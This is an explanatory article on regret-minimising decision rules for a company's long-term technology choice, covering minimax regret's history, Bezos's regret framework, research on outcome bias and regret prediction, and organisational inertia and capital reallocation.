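# Regret-minimising rules for choosing a company's long-term direction when reversal is costly

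## What regret means in a choice of company direction

A company sometimes has to build factories, hire engineers and sign supply contracts for one of two technologies years before anyone can know which will win. The outcome will depend on customers, competitors and governments. Regret-minimising rules are a family of methods for making such a choice, drawn from decision theory, the study of how to choose when the outcome depends on things outside the chooser's control. They compare the result of each choice with the best result the company could have had if it had known the future.

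Managers also use regret more loosely, by asking which choice the company would most regret five years from now. Jeff Bezos asked himself something similar before leaving a finance job to found Amazon. Asking this question can lead to a different choice than applying the formal rules.

### Directions, states and payoffs

A hypothetical company sells products built on an old technology and is considering a new one. Its possible *directions* are to stay with the old technology, move to the new one or, perhaps, split its money between them. The *horizon* is the date from which the company looks back, here usually five years after the choice. A *state*, or scenario, is one way the world may turn out by the horizon, such as the new technology taking over the market or stalling. The *payoff* is a number, usually an amount of money, for how well the company has done by the horizon, given its direction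 and the state. It should include the value of what the company still owns at that point, since a factory that opened in the fourth year will have barely begun to earn.

*Regret*, in a given state, is the best payoff that any available direction would have given, minus the payoff of the direction taken. If the company earned 20 in a state where another direction would have earned 60, its regret is 60 − 20 = 40. In symbols, with P(d, s) for the payoff of direction d in state s:

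R(d, s) = [largest P(d′, s) over all available directions d′] − P(d, s)

Regret is never below zero, and in every state at least one direction has zero regret. The company supplies the payoffs and the list of states used to calculate it. Manski (2019) points out in *Econometrics for Decision Making* that the payoffs express what the chooser wants and the list of states expresses what the chooser believes possible, so both are subjective.

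Regret is the part of a bad result that a different choice would have avoided. If a recession would have cost the company 30 whichever technology it backed, the recession adds nothing to its regret.

The best-known formal rule is *minimax regret*, which planners also call least worst regret. The company finds each direction's largest regret across all states, then chooses the direction for which it is smallest. Halpern and Pass (2008) explain in *Iterated Regret Minimization* that if an act has a largest regret of 2, its result is guaranteed to be within 2 of the best possible result in every state, even compared with that of someone who knew the state in advance. The rule is needed only when each direction is better than the others in some state. If one direction does at least as well as another in every state and better in at least one, almost all decision theorists would drop the worse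 of the two.

### The feeling and the shortfall

*Felt regret* is the emotion a person has, or expects to have, when looking back at a choice. It is easy to confuse with the measured kind, which is a shortfall. Savage (1972), one of the founders of the formal theory, called this shortfall "loss" in *The Foundations of Statistics*, the second edition of a 1954 book, because he thought "regret" was "charged with emotion" and might suggest that people always find out how much they lost.

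A company that stays with the old technology may never learn what it would have earned from the new one. Its measured regret is still the difference between the two payoffs, even though nobody observes one of them. Managers usually feel regret only when something prompts it, such as a competitor who went the other way and prospered. They can therefore feel none after earning 20 where 60 was possible, if 20 was more than they had budgeted for. They can also feel dreadful about a choice with zero measured regret, because even the best direction lost money in the state that occurred.

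Anderson and Zachary (2022), in *Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty*, describe research in which people who expect to feel regret give up some financial return to avoid it. They also define variants of measured regret that compare a decision's result with the average or median result of all the possible decisions, instead of the best one. These variants would suit a manager who is judged against a typical result, as probably happens when shareholders compare a company with its competitors.

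Managers who answer the five-year question tend to picture one or two futures and notice how they would feel in them. Someone applying minimax regret has to go through every state on the list and count a dull state as much as a vivid one. So the managers of the invented company might feel sure that missing the new technology would hurt most, while the payoffs show a larger shortfall from moving to it and having it stall. The managers may be sensing something the payoffs leave out, such as the company's reputation with the engineers it wants to hire, or they may only be reacting to the story that is easier to imagine. When the feeling and the payoffs disagree, it helps to ask which payoff would have to change, and by how much, for the feeling to be right.

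### Why a long horizon often leaves no agreed probabilities

Under *risk*, the chooser knows the probability of each state, while under *uncertainty* the people concerned have no agreed probabilities. An insurer pricing fire cover for ordinary houses is close to risk, because it has records of many houses. A contest between two particular technologies is closer to uncertainty, because it happens only once.

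Zachary (2016), in *Least worst regret analysis for decision making under uncertainty*, gives two reasons why planners often cannot attach probabilities to scenarios. They may have too little data, or the future may depend on decisions that others, such as politicians, have not yet made and that it may be inappropriate for a planner to guess at. Both problems grow as the horizon lengthens. Anderson and Zachary give the example of British home heating, which might move largely to hydrogen or largely to electric heat pumps. The outcome depends on government action, technical development and public attitudes, and they see no reasonable way to put probabilities on hydrogen's possible shares in 2040 and beyond.

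*Making decisions in large worlds*, a paper on the limits of probability-based decision theory, describes a related distinction that Savage drew with two proverbs. In a small world a person can always look before leaping, while in a large world there are some bridges that nobody can cross before coming to them. Choosing a technology for the next decade looks much more like a decision in a large world.

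People who are uncertain in this sense often still have a view about a technology, even if they would hesitate to call it a probability. A rule without probabilities ignores that view. In his 1954 book, Savage imagined being offered an even-money, five-dollar bet that internal combustion engines would be obsolete in American cars by 1970. The largest possible regret is five dollars whether one takes the bet or refuses it, so minimax regret amounts to tossing a coin. Savage expected readers to find that silly and to see a bet against obsolescence as a sound investment.

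Savage held that a single person always has some odds in mind, so complete ignorance never arises for an individual. But members of a group, such as a jury or a company's board, may each hold firm odds and still disagree, and nobody has a neutral reason to prefer one member's odds to another's. For this case Savage suggested a group form of the rule. Each member uses their own odds to work out the average payoff of every direction, then notes how far each falls short of the highest. The group takes the direction whose largest shortfall for any member is smallest. If that shortfall is small, no member has to accept what looks to them like a serious mistake. Savage also called the method "flagrantly undemocratic", because an opinion counts the same whether one member holds it or nine do.

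### Where the rule came from

The regret rule grew out of a more pessimistic one. Abraham Wald, a statistician who wanted to treat statistical problems as decisions with costs, proposed in 1939 choosing the procedure whose greatest expected loss is smallest (Giocoli, 2011, *From Wald to Savage*). He did so because probabilities are often unavailable. In *Statistical Decision Functions* (1950), he observed that in many problems nobody can assume that a prior probability distribution over the states exists, and that where one does exist, the experimenter usually does not know it. Wald admitted that Nature hardly wishes to harm the experimenter, but thought it "not unreasonable" to behave as if it did.

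In a 1951 review of Wald's book in the *Journal of the American Statistical Association*, Savage turned Wald's worst-case rule into a regret rule by changing how loss is measured. Wald had treated loss as the negative of income, while Savage measured it as the gap between the income obtained and the most that any act would have brought in the same state. This gap is the regret defined above. The two measures agree only when the best attainable income is zero in every state. Savage called Wald's version "ultrapessimistic".

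A person is about to climb a ladder that may be defective. Throwing it away and buying another costs 1. Using it gains 1 if it is sound and causes an injury equal to a loss of 10 if it is defective. The worst payoff is −1 for throwing it away and −10 for using it, so anyone who considers only the worst payoffs throws it away.

Now suppose the person can test the ladder for free, but the test is wrong one time in a hundred. Following the test with a defective ladder gives an average payoff of 0.99 × (−1) + 0.01 × (−10) = −1.09. That is still below −1, so a person who looks only at worst payoffs must again throw the ladder away, and the same holds for any test that sometimes passes a defective ladder. Under the regret rule, the person follows the test, because doing so falls short of the best result by 0.09 if the ladder is defective and by 0.02 if it is sound, whereas throwing away a sound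 ladder falls short by 2. A company that looked only at worst payoffs could likewise find that no amount of market research changed its plans.

Savage thought the idea of minimising regret was Wald's until Wald said in conversation that it was Savage's invention. But the Swiss economist Jürg Niehans had published it three years before Savage's review, in *Zur Preisbildungen bei ungewissen Erwartungen* (Niehans, 1948), a German-language article on how prices form under uncertain expectations. Halpern and Pass credit Niehans and Savage with introducing regret minimisation independently.

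Zachary wrongly dates minimax regret to the early 1980s and credits it to the economists Graham Loomes and Robert Sugden, David Bell and Peter Fishburn. Sinn (1980) had already listed the minimax regret principle of Niehans and Savage among the "classical rules" that need no probabilities, and Anderson and Zachary refer to Savage's 1951 article as the original paper. The mistake probably comes from the two meanings of "regret". Loomes, Sugden and Bell worked on regret theory, which explains people's choices by the regret they expect to feel, whereas minimax regret is advice about how to choose. Manski stresses the same division between descriptive and prescriptive work. It matters to a company because evidence that people dislike regret does not show that minimising the largest regret will serve the company well.

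### Why costly reversal raises the stakes

If a company could change direction instantly and at no cost, its first choice would matter little. It could start with either technology, watch the market, and switch once the winner was clear. Its regret would be the gains it missed before switching.

Savage relied on a similar point in defending the regret rule. He found the rule acceptable mainly when the smallest achievable maximum regret was itself small, and thought this happened often because people can easily make an observation before they act, as in the ladder test. For a company choosing a technology, the most informative observation often comes from the market, some years after the company has committed its money. Changing direction then means writing off plant, retraining or replacing staff, and losing sales during the change, so the maximum regret can stay large however closely the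 company watches the market.

Anderson and Zachary acknowledge that their analysis leaves out this difficulty. They assume a single decision, made at one time, that does not affect the scenarios. Real decisions close off some later choices and open others, and some are self-reinforcing. For example, a large company that moves to the new technology may help that technology succeed. A simple comparison of directions and states treats the choice as final, so it overstates the regret of a direction the company could easily leave and is most accurate for one it could not leave at all.

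## How to ask which choice you would regret in five years

Unlike most companies' choices of direction, Jeff Bezos's best-known decision would have been fairly easy to reverse. In 1994 he was 30 and had a good job at a Wall Street firm when he told his boss that he wanted to start a company selling books online. Bezos said in an interview with the Academy of Achievement that his boss took him on a two-hour walk in Central Park, told him the idea would be better for somebody who did not already have a good job, and persuaded him to think about it for 48 hours.

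Bezos imagined himself at 80, wanting to have as few regrets as possible. He called this a "regret minimization framework". He was sure he would not regret having tried and failed, but that never having tried would haunt him every day. Taking this long view also helped him ignore the annual bonus he would lose by leaving his job mid-year.

In Summit's *Jeff Bezos*, the transcript of a conference conversation with his brother Mark, Bezos saw a 100% chance of regret if he did not try to start Amazon and "basically a 0% chance" if he tried and failed. He guessed that if Amazon had not worked, he would be a very happy software engineer. That fallback probably explains much of why he expected so little regret from failing. A company that has closed its old factories has no similar fallback.

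When Jeff Bezos put his regret at zero if Amazon failed, he meant the regret he would feel. His measured regret would have been the pay he gave up minus whatever the start-up left him, which could have been a large sum. He also tells the story as someone who succeeded. Interviewers rarely seek out people who left good jobs, failed and wished they had stayed, so we cannot tell from his story how often the method works.

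Bezos told the conference that such decisions are personal and "not like data-driven business decisions", so using his question to choose a company's direction goes beyond what he recommended. He described Amazon's own choices as trying things and backing out. Amazon opened an auction site and then a fixed-price version, and nobody came to either. Each failure lasted a year or a year and a half, and then the company found a format that worked. Bezos has elsewhere called reversible decisions like these two-way doors.

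The five-year version of the question seems to have no standard source, though it does appear in journalism. Technology Magazine (2026) asked an interviewee which decision chief executives would regret most in five years. Like Bezos, the interviewee named a failure to act, which in this case was putting near-term priorities first and delaying the groundwork for using AI widely.

### Putting the question to a company

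Bezos was deciding for himself, so he could leave much unstated, but a group of managers has to agree on what the question means before they can compare their answers. A workable procedure has six steps.

1. List the directions, including no change. The managers of the invented company would write down staying with the old technology, moving to the new one and splitting the money, and describe all three at similar length. In *What You See Is What You Regret*, researchers drew people's attention to only some of the available options and found that this increased regret, both over things people had done and over things they had not. Drawing attention to a larger set of options weakened the regret.

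2. Choose a calendar date, such as 31 December 2031. It should be late enough for the investment to show results and early enough for people to describe the market with some confidence. If a new factory takes four years to open, a five-year date will catch nearly all of its costs and almost none of its sales, and people will expect to regret building it.

3. Name the people who will look back on that date, by job if not by name.

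4. Write down what each of them will know by then. They will probably know whether the new technology took over and how the main competitors did. They may never know what the company would have earned by going the other way.

5. Ask about every direction in both good and bad states. With two technologies and two states (the new technology takes over or it stalls), the managers have to imagine moving and staying in each state, which makes four cases. Bezos described only two, trying and failing, and not trying. He did not mention the case in which he kept his job and online bookselling came to nothing. He might have felt relieved then, and relief in that case is a reason for staying.

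6. Record the answers and the reasons for them before anyone knows the outcome. People should write alone before they discuss, since a chief executive who speaks first can easily settle everyone else's answer.

### Whose regret counts

People can honestly give opposite answers about which choice they would regret in five years, because the same outcome affects them differently. A chief executive who expects to leave in three years will look back as a former employee, perhaps with a reputation to protect and no shares left. If the company moves to a new technology and it stalls, an investor with small stakes in many companies loses a little money, and may even own part of a competitor that succeeded. An engineer at the old plant, who has only one employer, may lose a job.

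Temperament also affects how people judge regret. In *At Least I Tried*, people read short stories about someone who acted and someone who did not, and rated how much regret each would feel. In three of the four stories where the researchers measured this, readers who focus more on gains and advancement than on safety and duty attributed less regret to the person who acted. Managers who rose by taking chances will probably forgive failure more easily than their staff or lenders would.

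The simplest remedy is to ask at least one person who would bear the loss in each bad case. Averaging their answers would hide their disagreements. Savage's group rule was designed for disagreements about the odds, and it does not help when people agree on the odds but disagree about whose loss matters. In that case, the board has to decide directly what the company owes to whom.

### A bad outcome and a bad decision

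People looking back also have to separate regret over how things turned out from regret over how they chose, because the quality of a decision doesn't fully determine its outcome. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*, tested whether people judge decisions separately from their outcomes. They asked 20 undergraduates to rate the thinking behind medical decisions on a scale from 3 (clearly correct) to −3 (incorrect and inexcusable). In one case, a physician decides to perform a heart operation that would relieve a man's pain and add five years to his life expectancy, but kills 8% of the patients who have it. The students rated the decision 0.85 on average when the operation succeeded and −0.05 when the man died.

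The students knew the 8% risk in both versions, so the death gave them no new information about the quality of the choice. Baron and Hershey call this effect outcome bias. In their experiment each student saw both versions, and many remembered their earlier rating and repeated it. Aiyer, Kam and colleagues repeated the heart case with 692 people who each saw only one version (*Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, 2023). The average rating was 1.78 after success and 0.68 after failure. Even the 44 people who said outcomes should not count gave higher ratings after success, 1.71 against 0.96. Most of the others thought outcomes should count.

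Baron and Hershey accept that in ordinary life an outcome is fair evidence of a decision's quality when the judge does not know what the decider knew, because bad results are more common after bad decisions. The students in their experiment did not have this reason to rely on the outcome, because they were given everything the physician knew. A company can give its directors the same kind of information by writing a record when it makes the decision. Five years later, a director who can read what the managers knew, thought likely and feared has much less reason to judge the decision by its result.

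A record made at the time of a decision is more reliable than memory. Baron and Hershey describe an experiment by the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff in which people who had been told how a story ended overestimated the odds that others, not knowing the ending, had given it. If the new technology takes over, the managers who stayed with the old one will probably remember the takeover as more obvious than it was.

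The outcome of the rejected option also distorts judgement. In Baron and Hershey's experiments with money gambles, people rated the thinking behind a choice more highly when the rejected option had turned out badly. So a competitor's bankruptcy can make the decision to stay look wise, whatever the reasons for it. Aiyer and colleagues also cite research on basketball coaches, who were more likely to change their strategy after a loss, even one so narrow that they could learn little from it.

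Aiyer and colleagues point to a partial remedy from earlier experiments, in which the bias shrank when researchers drew attention to the deciders' intentions before asking for a verdict. A company can do the same by reading out the recorded reasons for a choice before discussing its results. It can also split the five-year question in two: in this case, would we wish that things had gone differently, and would we choose the same way again knowing only what we know today? If both answers are yes, the case is one of bad luck and gives little reason to change direction.

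### What people regret after days and after decades

Psychologists long thought that people regret their actions more than their failures to act. In a well-known problem by Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, Mr. Paul considers switching his shares to another company but decides against it, and would have been $1,200 better off if he had switched. Mr. George switches his shares and would have been $1,200 better off if he had not. Of the respondents, 92% thought that Mr. George would feel more regret.

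In *The Temporal Pattern to the Experience of Regret*, Gilovich and Medvec (1994) noticed that people looking back over their lives seem to complain mostly of things they never did. They telephoned 60 adults in Syracuse, New York, and 75% said they regretted things they had not done more than things they had done. They then asked 77 people, among them retired professors, nursing-home residents, students and university staff, to describe their biggest regrets. Leaving aside events outside people's control, 63% of the regrets were failures to act.

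Gilovich and Medvec explained the conflict by proposing that people regret actions more at first and failures to act more in the long run. In one experiment, 80 students read about Dave and Jim, who are both only moderately happy at their university. Dave stays and Jim transfers, and both come to wish they had done the opposite. Of the students, 76% thought Jim would feel more regret at first, but 64% thought Dave would feel more in the long run. Gilovich and Medvec also approached 32 adults in places such as bus stops and laundry rooms and asked about their own regrets. For the past week, 53% regretted an action most, but for their whole lives, 84% regretted a failure to act most.

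Yeung (2021), in *Revisiting the temporal pattern of regret in action and inaction*, repeated four of these studies online with 988 participants, using much larger groups than the originals. When asked directly what they regretted more, people again chose failures to act, and readers of the Dave and Jim story again expected Jim's regret to fade and Dave's to last. These effects were about half the original size. The bus-stop study, in which people compared their own largest regrets over a week and over a lifetime, did not replicate.

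Richardson and Gilovich (2023), in *A very public replication of the temporal pattern to people's regrets*, repeated that study at a museum of psychology in Chicago. Each visitor got a card asking about regrets from either the last few days or their life so far, and the museum collected 2,600 usable cards. For the last few days, 58% of visitors were more troubled by something they had done than by something they had not done. For life so far, 51% were more troubled by an action and 49% by a failure to act. Regrets over inaction were more common over the longer period, but the increase was far smaller than in the original study, where they reached 84%. Richardson and Gilovich suspect that many visitors were young and had less life to look back on.

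The best-supported finding is that people reliably expect someone who failed to change course to suffer more in the long run. They are less consistent when they compare their own largest regrets. Answers to the five-year question are predictions, so they will tend to reflect this expectation whether or not the regret follows. Yeung suggests that the difference between people's predictions and their own regrets may come partly from wording, since the Dave and Jim story contrasts changing with not changing, while the bus-stop study contrasted acting with not acting. A company choosing between an old and a new technology is, like Dave and Jim, deciding whether to change.

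The studies of people's own regrets also compared regrets over days with regrets over a lifetime. Five years lies somewhere between, so the pull towards action should be weaker than it was for Bezos, who looked back from 80. Gilovich, Medvec and Kahneman disagreed over whether long-term regrets of inaction are mostly wistful and not very painful. Their joint paper, *Varieties of regret*, found that regrets over actions bring mainly "hot" emotions such as anger, while regrets over inaction are partly wistful and partly despairing. If a manager says that missing the new technology would be the greatest regret, it is worth asking whether they expect occasional wistfulness or years of despair.

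### How well people predict regret

*Looking forward to looking backward* (Gilbert, Morewedge and colleagues, 2004) compared the regret people expect with the regret they feel. Subway riders predicted that they would feel much worse about just missing a train than about missing it by a wide margin, but riders who had just missed one reported no more regret than those who had missed it by a lot. In a second study, students entered a contest to rank household products by price, making two guesses and choosing one to enter. They expected to feel especially bad if the rejected guess turned out to be right, but those who lost that way felt less bad than predicted. Gilbert and colleagues concluded that people who pay to avoid regret may be buying "emotional insurance that they do not actually need".

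Fernandez-Duque and Landers (2008), in *Feeling more regret than I would have imagined*, changed the contest used by Gilbert and colleagues and got the opposite result. Gilbert and colleagues had given losers a small consolation prize and waited three minutes before asking how they felt. Fernandez-Duque and Landers gave no prize and asked immediately. Students marked their regret on a 225-millimetre line. Those who imagined losing when the guess they had rejected was right averaged 104 millimetres, and those who believed it had really happened averaged 146. The second average comes from only 18 students, because the researchers excluded 12 others in that group who did not believe the set-up.

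The two results fit together if regret fades once people have time and material to explain a loss away. After five years, managers will have had plenty of both. They can say that the company learned a great deal, or that nobody could have foreseen the recession. If regret does fade this way, they will usually feel less of it than they predict today, though the size of the error varies. In *Biased Forecasting of Postdecisional Affect*, Sevdalis and Harvey (2007) found that people overpredicted their regret after a failed negotiation but slightly underpredicted it when their course marks came back. Fernandez-Duque and Landers also cite evidence that people underestimate how much they will regret following bad advice and overestimate how much they will regret refusing good advice. A board about to follow a consultant's recommendation could therefore worry too little about the chance that it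 is wrong.

Regret also depends on what people learn about the option they rejected. The psychologist Marcel Zeelenberg defines regret as what people feel when they realise or imagine that they would be better off had they decided differently, so it requires a comparison. In Fernandez-Duque and Landers's contest experiment, students who learned that their rejected guess was right averaged 146 millimetres of regret, while students who learned that both guesses were wrong averaged 66, although both groups had missed the same $10.

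Managers trying to avoid the feeling of regret may follow the rest of their industry, because that choice leaves the least to compare it with. If the company and all its competitors move to a new technology, nobody will be left to show what staying with the old one would have earned. Writing down what each person will know in five years makes this tendency easier to spot.

Recent experience can also affect the answers. After the price contest, the students played a card game in which they could stop and keep their winnings or risk them for one more dollar. Of those who had just lost the contest when their other guess was right, 78% stopped, compared with 33% of those who had only imagined losing that way. A company that asks the five-year question a month after a failed product launch may get a more timid answer than it would have before the launch.

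### Which way the question leans

Imagining how a choice will look in five years helps people discount things that will no longer matter by then. For Bezos this was the bonus. For a company it might be next quarter's earnings, or the embarrassment of dropping a plan it has just announced. But some short-term problems determine whether the company will survive that long. If moving to the new technology would use up the company's cash in the second year, managers who consider only the fifth year miss the most important risk.

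Distance in time also makes old fears look smaller than they were. Gilovich, Medvec and a colleague asked Cornell students and graduates how much an extra course would have hurt their grades, sleep and social life in a typical term. Graduates who had left an average of three and a half years earlier expected less harm than current students did. Managers who imagine looking back on a decision to keep the current direction may likewise forget how good their reasons for caution were.

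Gilovich and Medvec point out that the harm from something a company did is limited to what happened, while the benefits of something it never did can be as large as anyone imagines. PsyPost's *New psychology research uncovers a hidden source of regret* (2022) reports research in which people felt regret partly because they overestimated the alternatives they had given up, though the participants were mostly white Americans. Asking which choice you would regret therefore favours the bold direction, particularly a missed opportunity that has already brought another company famous success.

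Managers can correct for this by writing two accounts of the same length, both dated five years ahead. In one, the company kept its existing technology and the new technology took over. In the other, the company moved to the new technology and it stalled. This second account should name the plants the company closed, the people it dismissed and the debt it still owes. If the managers' preference changes after reading both, their first answer depended on how easily they could picture one of the two futures.

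There is little evidence about regret in business, but what exists does not show that people regret inaction much more than action, as they do when they look back on their lives. *Why embracing regret is the best decision you can make* (Tuckett, 2024) describes an HSBC survey, on which Tuckett advised, that included 3,000 business leaders. About half said they often regret missed opportunities, and a similar share regret decisions they have made. Among the life regrets that Gilovich and Medvec collected, six were about an unwise financial step and two were about a financial step not taken. Eight regrets are weak evidence, but financial regrets are the ones on their list closest to a company's choice of direction.

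Companies may also differ from individuals because they can take longer to undo a bad decision. Gilovich and Medvec think that regret over actions fades partly because people repair the damage: someone who takes the wrong job finds another. When they asked people about their largest regret over an action and their largest over a failure to act, 65% said that they had made bigger changes to deal with the action. A large company may need years to make such changes, and the wrong direction may still be harming it on the date its managers chose for looking back.

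## Why large companies change direction slowly

Suppose the invented company stays with the old technology, and after two years its managers see that the new one is winning. If switching takes one year, the company will have two years of sales from the new technology before the five-year horizon, but if it takes four, the switch will be unfinished at the horizon. The longer a company takes to switch, the less of an early mistake it can repair by then.

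Large companies tend to be slow to change their core structure or direction. Researchers who study organisations call this persistent slowness *inertia*. Some of its causes are good business reasons, and others have more to do with habit or pride.

### Plant, skills and promises to outsiders

A factory designed for one technology is usually worth little for another, which can keep a company from changing direction even when its managers reason soundly. Suppose an old factory makes each unit for a running cost of 60. A new factory could make an equivalent unit for 70, of which 40 is running cost and 30 pays for the building. A newcomer chooses the new technology because building and running a factory of the old kind would cost it perhaps 85 per unit. The company that already owns the old factory cannot recover what it spent on the building, so it compares 60 with 70 and keeps the old factory.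 This remains cheaper until the old factory wears out or the new technology improves, but in the meantime the newcomer gains experience with the new technology.

Skills have a similar effect. People who have worked on the old technology for ten years are good at it and would be beginners at the new one. Le Mens, Hannan and Pólos (2014), in *Age-Related Structural Inertia*, point out that as people grow more competent, they expect to lose more from a change. People may also resist a change because they expect to regret not opposing it if their jobs then get worse. Felt regret can therefore lead employees to resist a change that it leads the board to favour.

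Suppliers and customers also tie a company to its current direction. A contract to buy components for the old technology may have years to run, and customers who have designed their own products around that technology will ask for improvements to it before they ask for a replacement. According to the McKinsey Quarterly article *How to put your money where your strategy is* (2012), companies in capital-intensive industries often have to commit money to long-term programmes more than five years ahead. Part of such a company's spending for the next five years is therefore already settled when its managers consider which choice they would regret.

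### Budgets, politics and self-justification

Most companies start planning next year's budget from this year's. McKinsey's consultants tested the effect of this in a game in which several groups of senior executives divided a capital budget among the businesses of a fictitious company. All the players saw the same forecasts of growth and returns, but only half saw how the company had divided its money the year before. The players without last year's figures followed the forecasts. The others stayed much closer to last year's pattern, although it had little to do with future returns. The article about the game gives neither the number of players nor the size of the difference, so the game is better as an illustration than as a measurement.

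Psychologists call this anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first number one saw. In real companies, internal politics strengthens it. A division head gains influence from the money the division attracts, and looks weak to colleagues if it gets less than last year. McKinsey found that companies that move a lot of money and companies that move little start new businesses and sell whole ones about equally often. They differed much more, by 170%, in how much they built up some existing businesses and cut back others, which usually means taking money from one manager and giving it to another.

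The managers of the invented company could therefore find it easy to approve a small project in the new technology but very hard to shrink the old division enough to pay for a large one. McKinsey Quarterly describes a company that made expansion in China a priority but named just three people to lead it, a small fraction of the number it needed. One remedy is to make divisions justify keeping their assets. When Lee Raymond ran Exxon Mobil, he had planners pick 3 to 5% of the company's assets each year for possible sale, and a division could keep a listed asset only by presenting a convincing plan to turn it round.

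Managers also defend their own past decisions. *Knee-Deep in the Big Muddy* (1976), by the organisational psychologist Barry Staw, examined *escalation of commitment*, in which people put more money into a failing course of action to justify what they have already spent. Business students played an executive dividing research money between a company's two divisions. Some had already chosen one division to fund, while others were told that a previous executive had chosen it. When that division had done badly, students who had chosen it themselves gave it more money than those who had inherited the choice.

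In the factory example, the company was right to ignore the money it had already spent. Managers who escalate treat such spending as a reason to spend more. Staw's students had only imaginary money to lose. Real managers also risk their reputations, which could make the effect stronger, but boards and lenders can stop them. If the managers of the invented company moved to the new technology and it stalled, they would face the same pressure, because they would have to justify closing the old plants.

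### How survival can favour organisations that resist change

In 1984 the sociologists Michael Hannan and John Freeman argued that organisations can be inert without anyone making a mistake. *Organizational Inertia and Momentum* (Kelly and Amburgey, 1991) sets out their argument before testing it. Customers, investors and staff prefer organisations that deliver what they promised, on time, and can explain how they used their resources. Eastern Air Lines guaranteed every passenger a seat on its shuttle, and on 12 June 1961 it flew an extra aircraft for one passenger when the scheduled one was full. The publicity more than made up for the cost of the flight. Similarly, patients want a licensed doctor who follows accepted procedures, perhaps more than they want a guarantee of full recovery.

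To perform reliably, an organisation has to keep much the same routines, roles and standards from day to day. Staff come to treat these as how things are done, and many have an interest in keeping them. The features that make an organisation dependable therefore also make it hard to change. If dependable organisations survive more often, most of the survivors will be organisations that resist change.

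A group of companies can become more rigid on average without any of them changing, if the flexible ones fail more often. Suppose that 50 of 100 young companies are rigid and reliable, and the other 50 are flexible and erratic. If 10 of the rigid ones and 30 of the flexible ones fail in the first ten years, 40 of the 60 survivors, or two-thirds, are rigid. In *The evolution of inertia*, Hannan, Pòlos and Carroll (2004) showed formally that the median level of inertia rises over time in a population with no new entrants. They also found that selection favours inertia more strongly when organisations are intricate and their internal connections are hard to see.

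A company's long and successful history is poor evidence that it can change direction quickly, because it may have survived in a market that rewarded consistency. Hannan and Freeman defined an organisation as having high inertia when it reorganises much more slowly than the conditions around it change. A company that takes four years to change direction is therefore slow in a market that changes every two years but fast enough in one that changes every twenty.

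Hannan and Freeman expected organisations to resist change most strongly in four core features, which are their stated goals, forms of authority, core technology and broad marketing strategy. They expected less resistance to changing peripheral features, such as joint ventures and mergers with similar businesses, which protect the core or connect it to the outside world. In their example, a university changes its textbooks all the time but would find it extraordinarily difficult to replace a liberal-arts curriculum with vocational training. They predicted that core changes would be rare and would raise the risk of failure.

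Switching to a new technology is a core change, while a joint venture with a firm that already uses it is closer to a peripheral change. A company that starts with the joint venture would probably meet less resistance, but it would also learn less about whether it could carry out the full switch.

### How one change forces others

Hannan later gave up the fixed list of four core features. In *Cascading Organizational Change* (2003), Hannan, Pólos and Carroll argued that a change is important when it forces many other changes. If one unit of a company changes its rules, other units' arrangements may no longer fit. When those units adjust, they may disrupt still more units.

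In one model, each company has a fixed probability that a change in one unit forces a change in a unit it governs. Suppose this probability is one half and a unit typically takes six months to adjust. If head office governs two divisions directly, a change at head office forces an average of 0.5 + 0.5 = 1 further change, or six months of adjustment. If head office governs one division, which in turn governs a factory, the average is 0.5 + 0.25 = 0.75 changes, or four and a half months. If head office also governs the factory directly, the average is 0.5 + 0.5 + 0.25 = 1.25 changes, or seven and a half months.

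Hannan and colleagues calculate the total time a company's units spend adjusting to a change by multiplying the typical time a unit takes to adjust, which they call viscosity, by the expected number of forced changes. The total includes every unit's time, even when units adjust at the same moment. Intricacy is their term for the expected number of forced changes, averaged over all the units where a change might start. Large companies often have many units, some of which answer to more than one superior, so one decision can keep them busy for a long time.

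People miss opportunities while they are reorganising. Before Hewlett-Packard spun off Agilent Technologies, its chief executive warned the units involved to "keep the plane flying", a reference to early pilots who crashed while trying to fix a warning light. Hannan and colleagues assume that missed opportunities slow the growth of a company's resources, and that a company with fewer resources is more likely to fail. They deduce that the added risk of failure rises with the product of intricacy and viscosity. They chose some of their assumptions for convenience, and the paper contains no data.

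Hannan and colleagues discuss a case that seems to go against the prediction. General Motors adopted a decentralised structure in 1920 and then had to change its product policy, coordination and financial policy to fit, yet it went on to dominate the car industry. Alfred Sloan, who designed the structure, thought General Motors would have been in a different position if competitors, including Ford, had not made large mistakes. Hannan and colleagues take this to mean that the whole industry was suffering from reorganisation at the same time. A company's lag thus harms it less when its competitors are just as slow.

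The model also helps explain why reversal is difficult. After several rounds of adjustment, each unit has adapted to its neighbours' new arrangements, so cancelling the original decision starts another round of changes instead of restoring the old company. The original decision may also revive old rules that everyone had forgotten, and these can create unforeseen conflicts.

### How slowly money moves

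McKinsey's consultants studied more than 1,600 US companies between 1990 and 2005 and compared the capital each business unit received in one year with what it received the year before. The average correlation was 0.92 across all industries, and for a third of the business units it was 0.99. A correlation of 1 would mean that last year's pattern of capital exactly predicted this year's. Some of this stability is sensible, since a large business needs more money than a small one every year, and a plant that takes three years to build needs money in all three.

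Over 15 years, the third of companies that moved the most capital between business units shifted an average of 56% of it. Their total returns to shareholders were about 30% higher each year than those of the third that moved the least. The 30% is relative, roughly 10% a year instead of 7.7%, which fits McKinsey's other estimate that such a company is worth about 40% more after 15 years. The companies that moved more capital were also 13% more likely to avoid takeover or bankruptcy.

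McKinsey sells advice on this kind of change, so an academic check is useful, although this one is not wholly independent because Dan Lovallo also co-wrote the McKinsey article. In *Resource re-allocation capabilities in internal capital markets* (2020), Lovallo, Brown and colleagues examined several thousand firms over 18 years. They found that profitability rose with the amount of capital a firm moved between its units each year and fell only among the most extreme movers, of which there were few.

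Lovallo and colleagues state that they cannot prove causality. Profitable firms may have more money to move, or attractive new markets may lead firms both to move capital and to earn high profits. The results are consistent with the view that most firms would gain from moving more capital, but that does not mean any given firm should. Moving money between existing businesses is also a milder step than replacing the technology the main business depends on.

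Le Mens, Hannan and Pólos used patents to measure how fast biotechnology firms changed. Their sample came from an earlier study by Jesper Sørensen and Toby Stuart, which found that older firms patented more often, but that their new patents stayed closer to their own previous work and had less influence on later discoveries. Le Mens and colleagues combined these tendencies into a single measure of speed. They described each patent by which of 2,458 technical subclasses the earlier patents it cited belonged to, and calculated how far a firm's portfolio moved each year.

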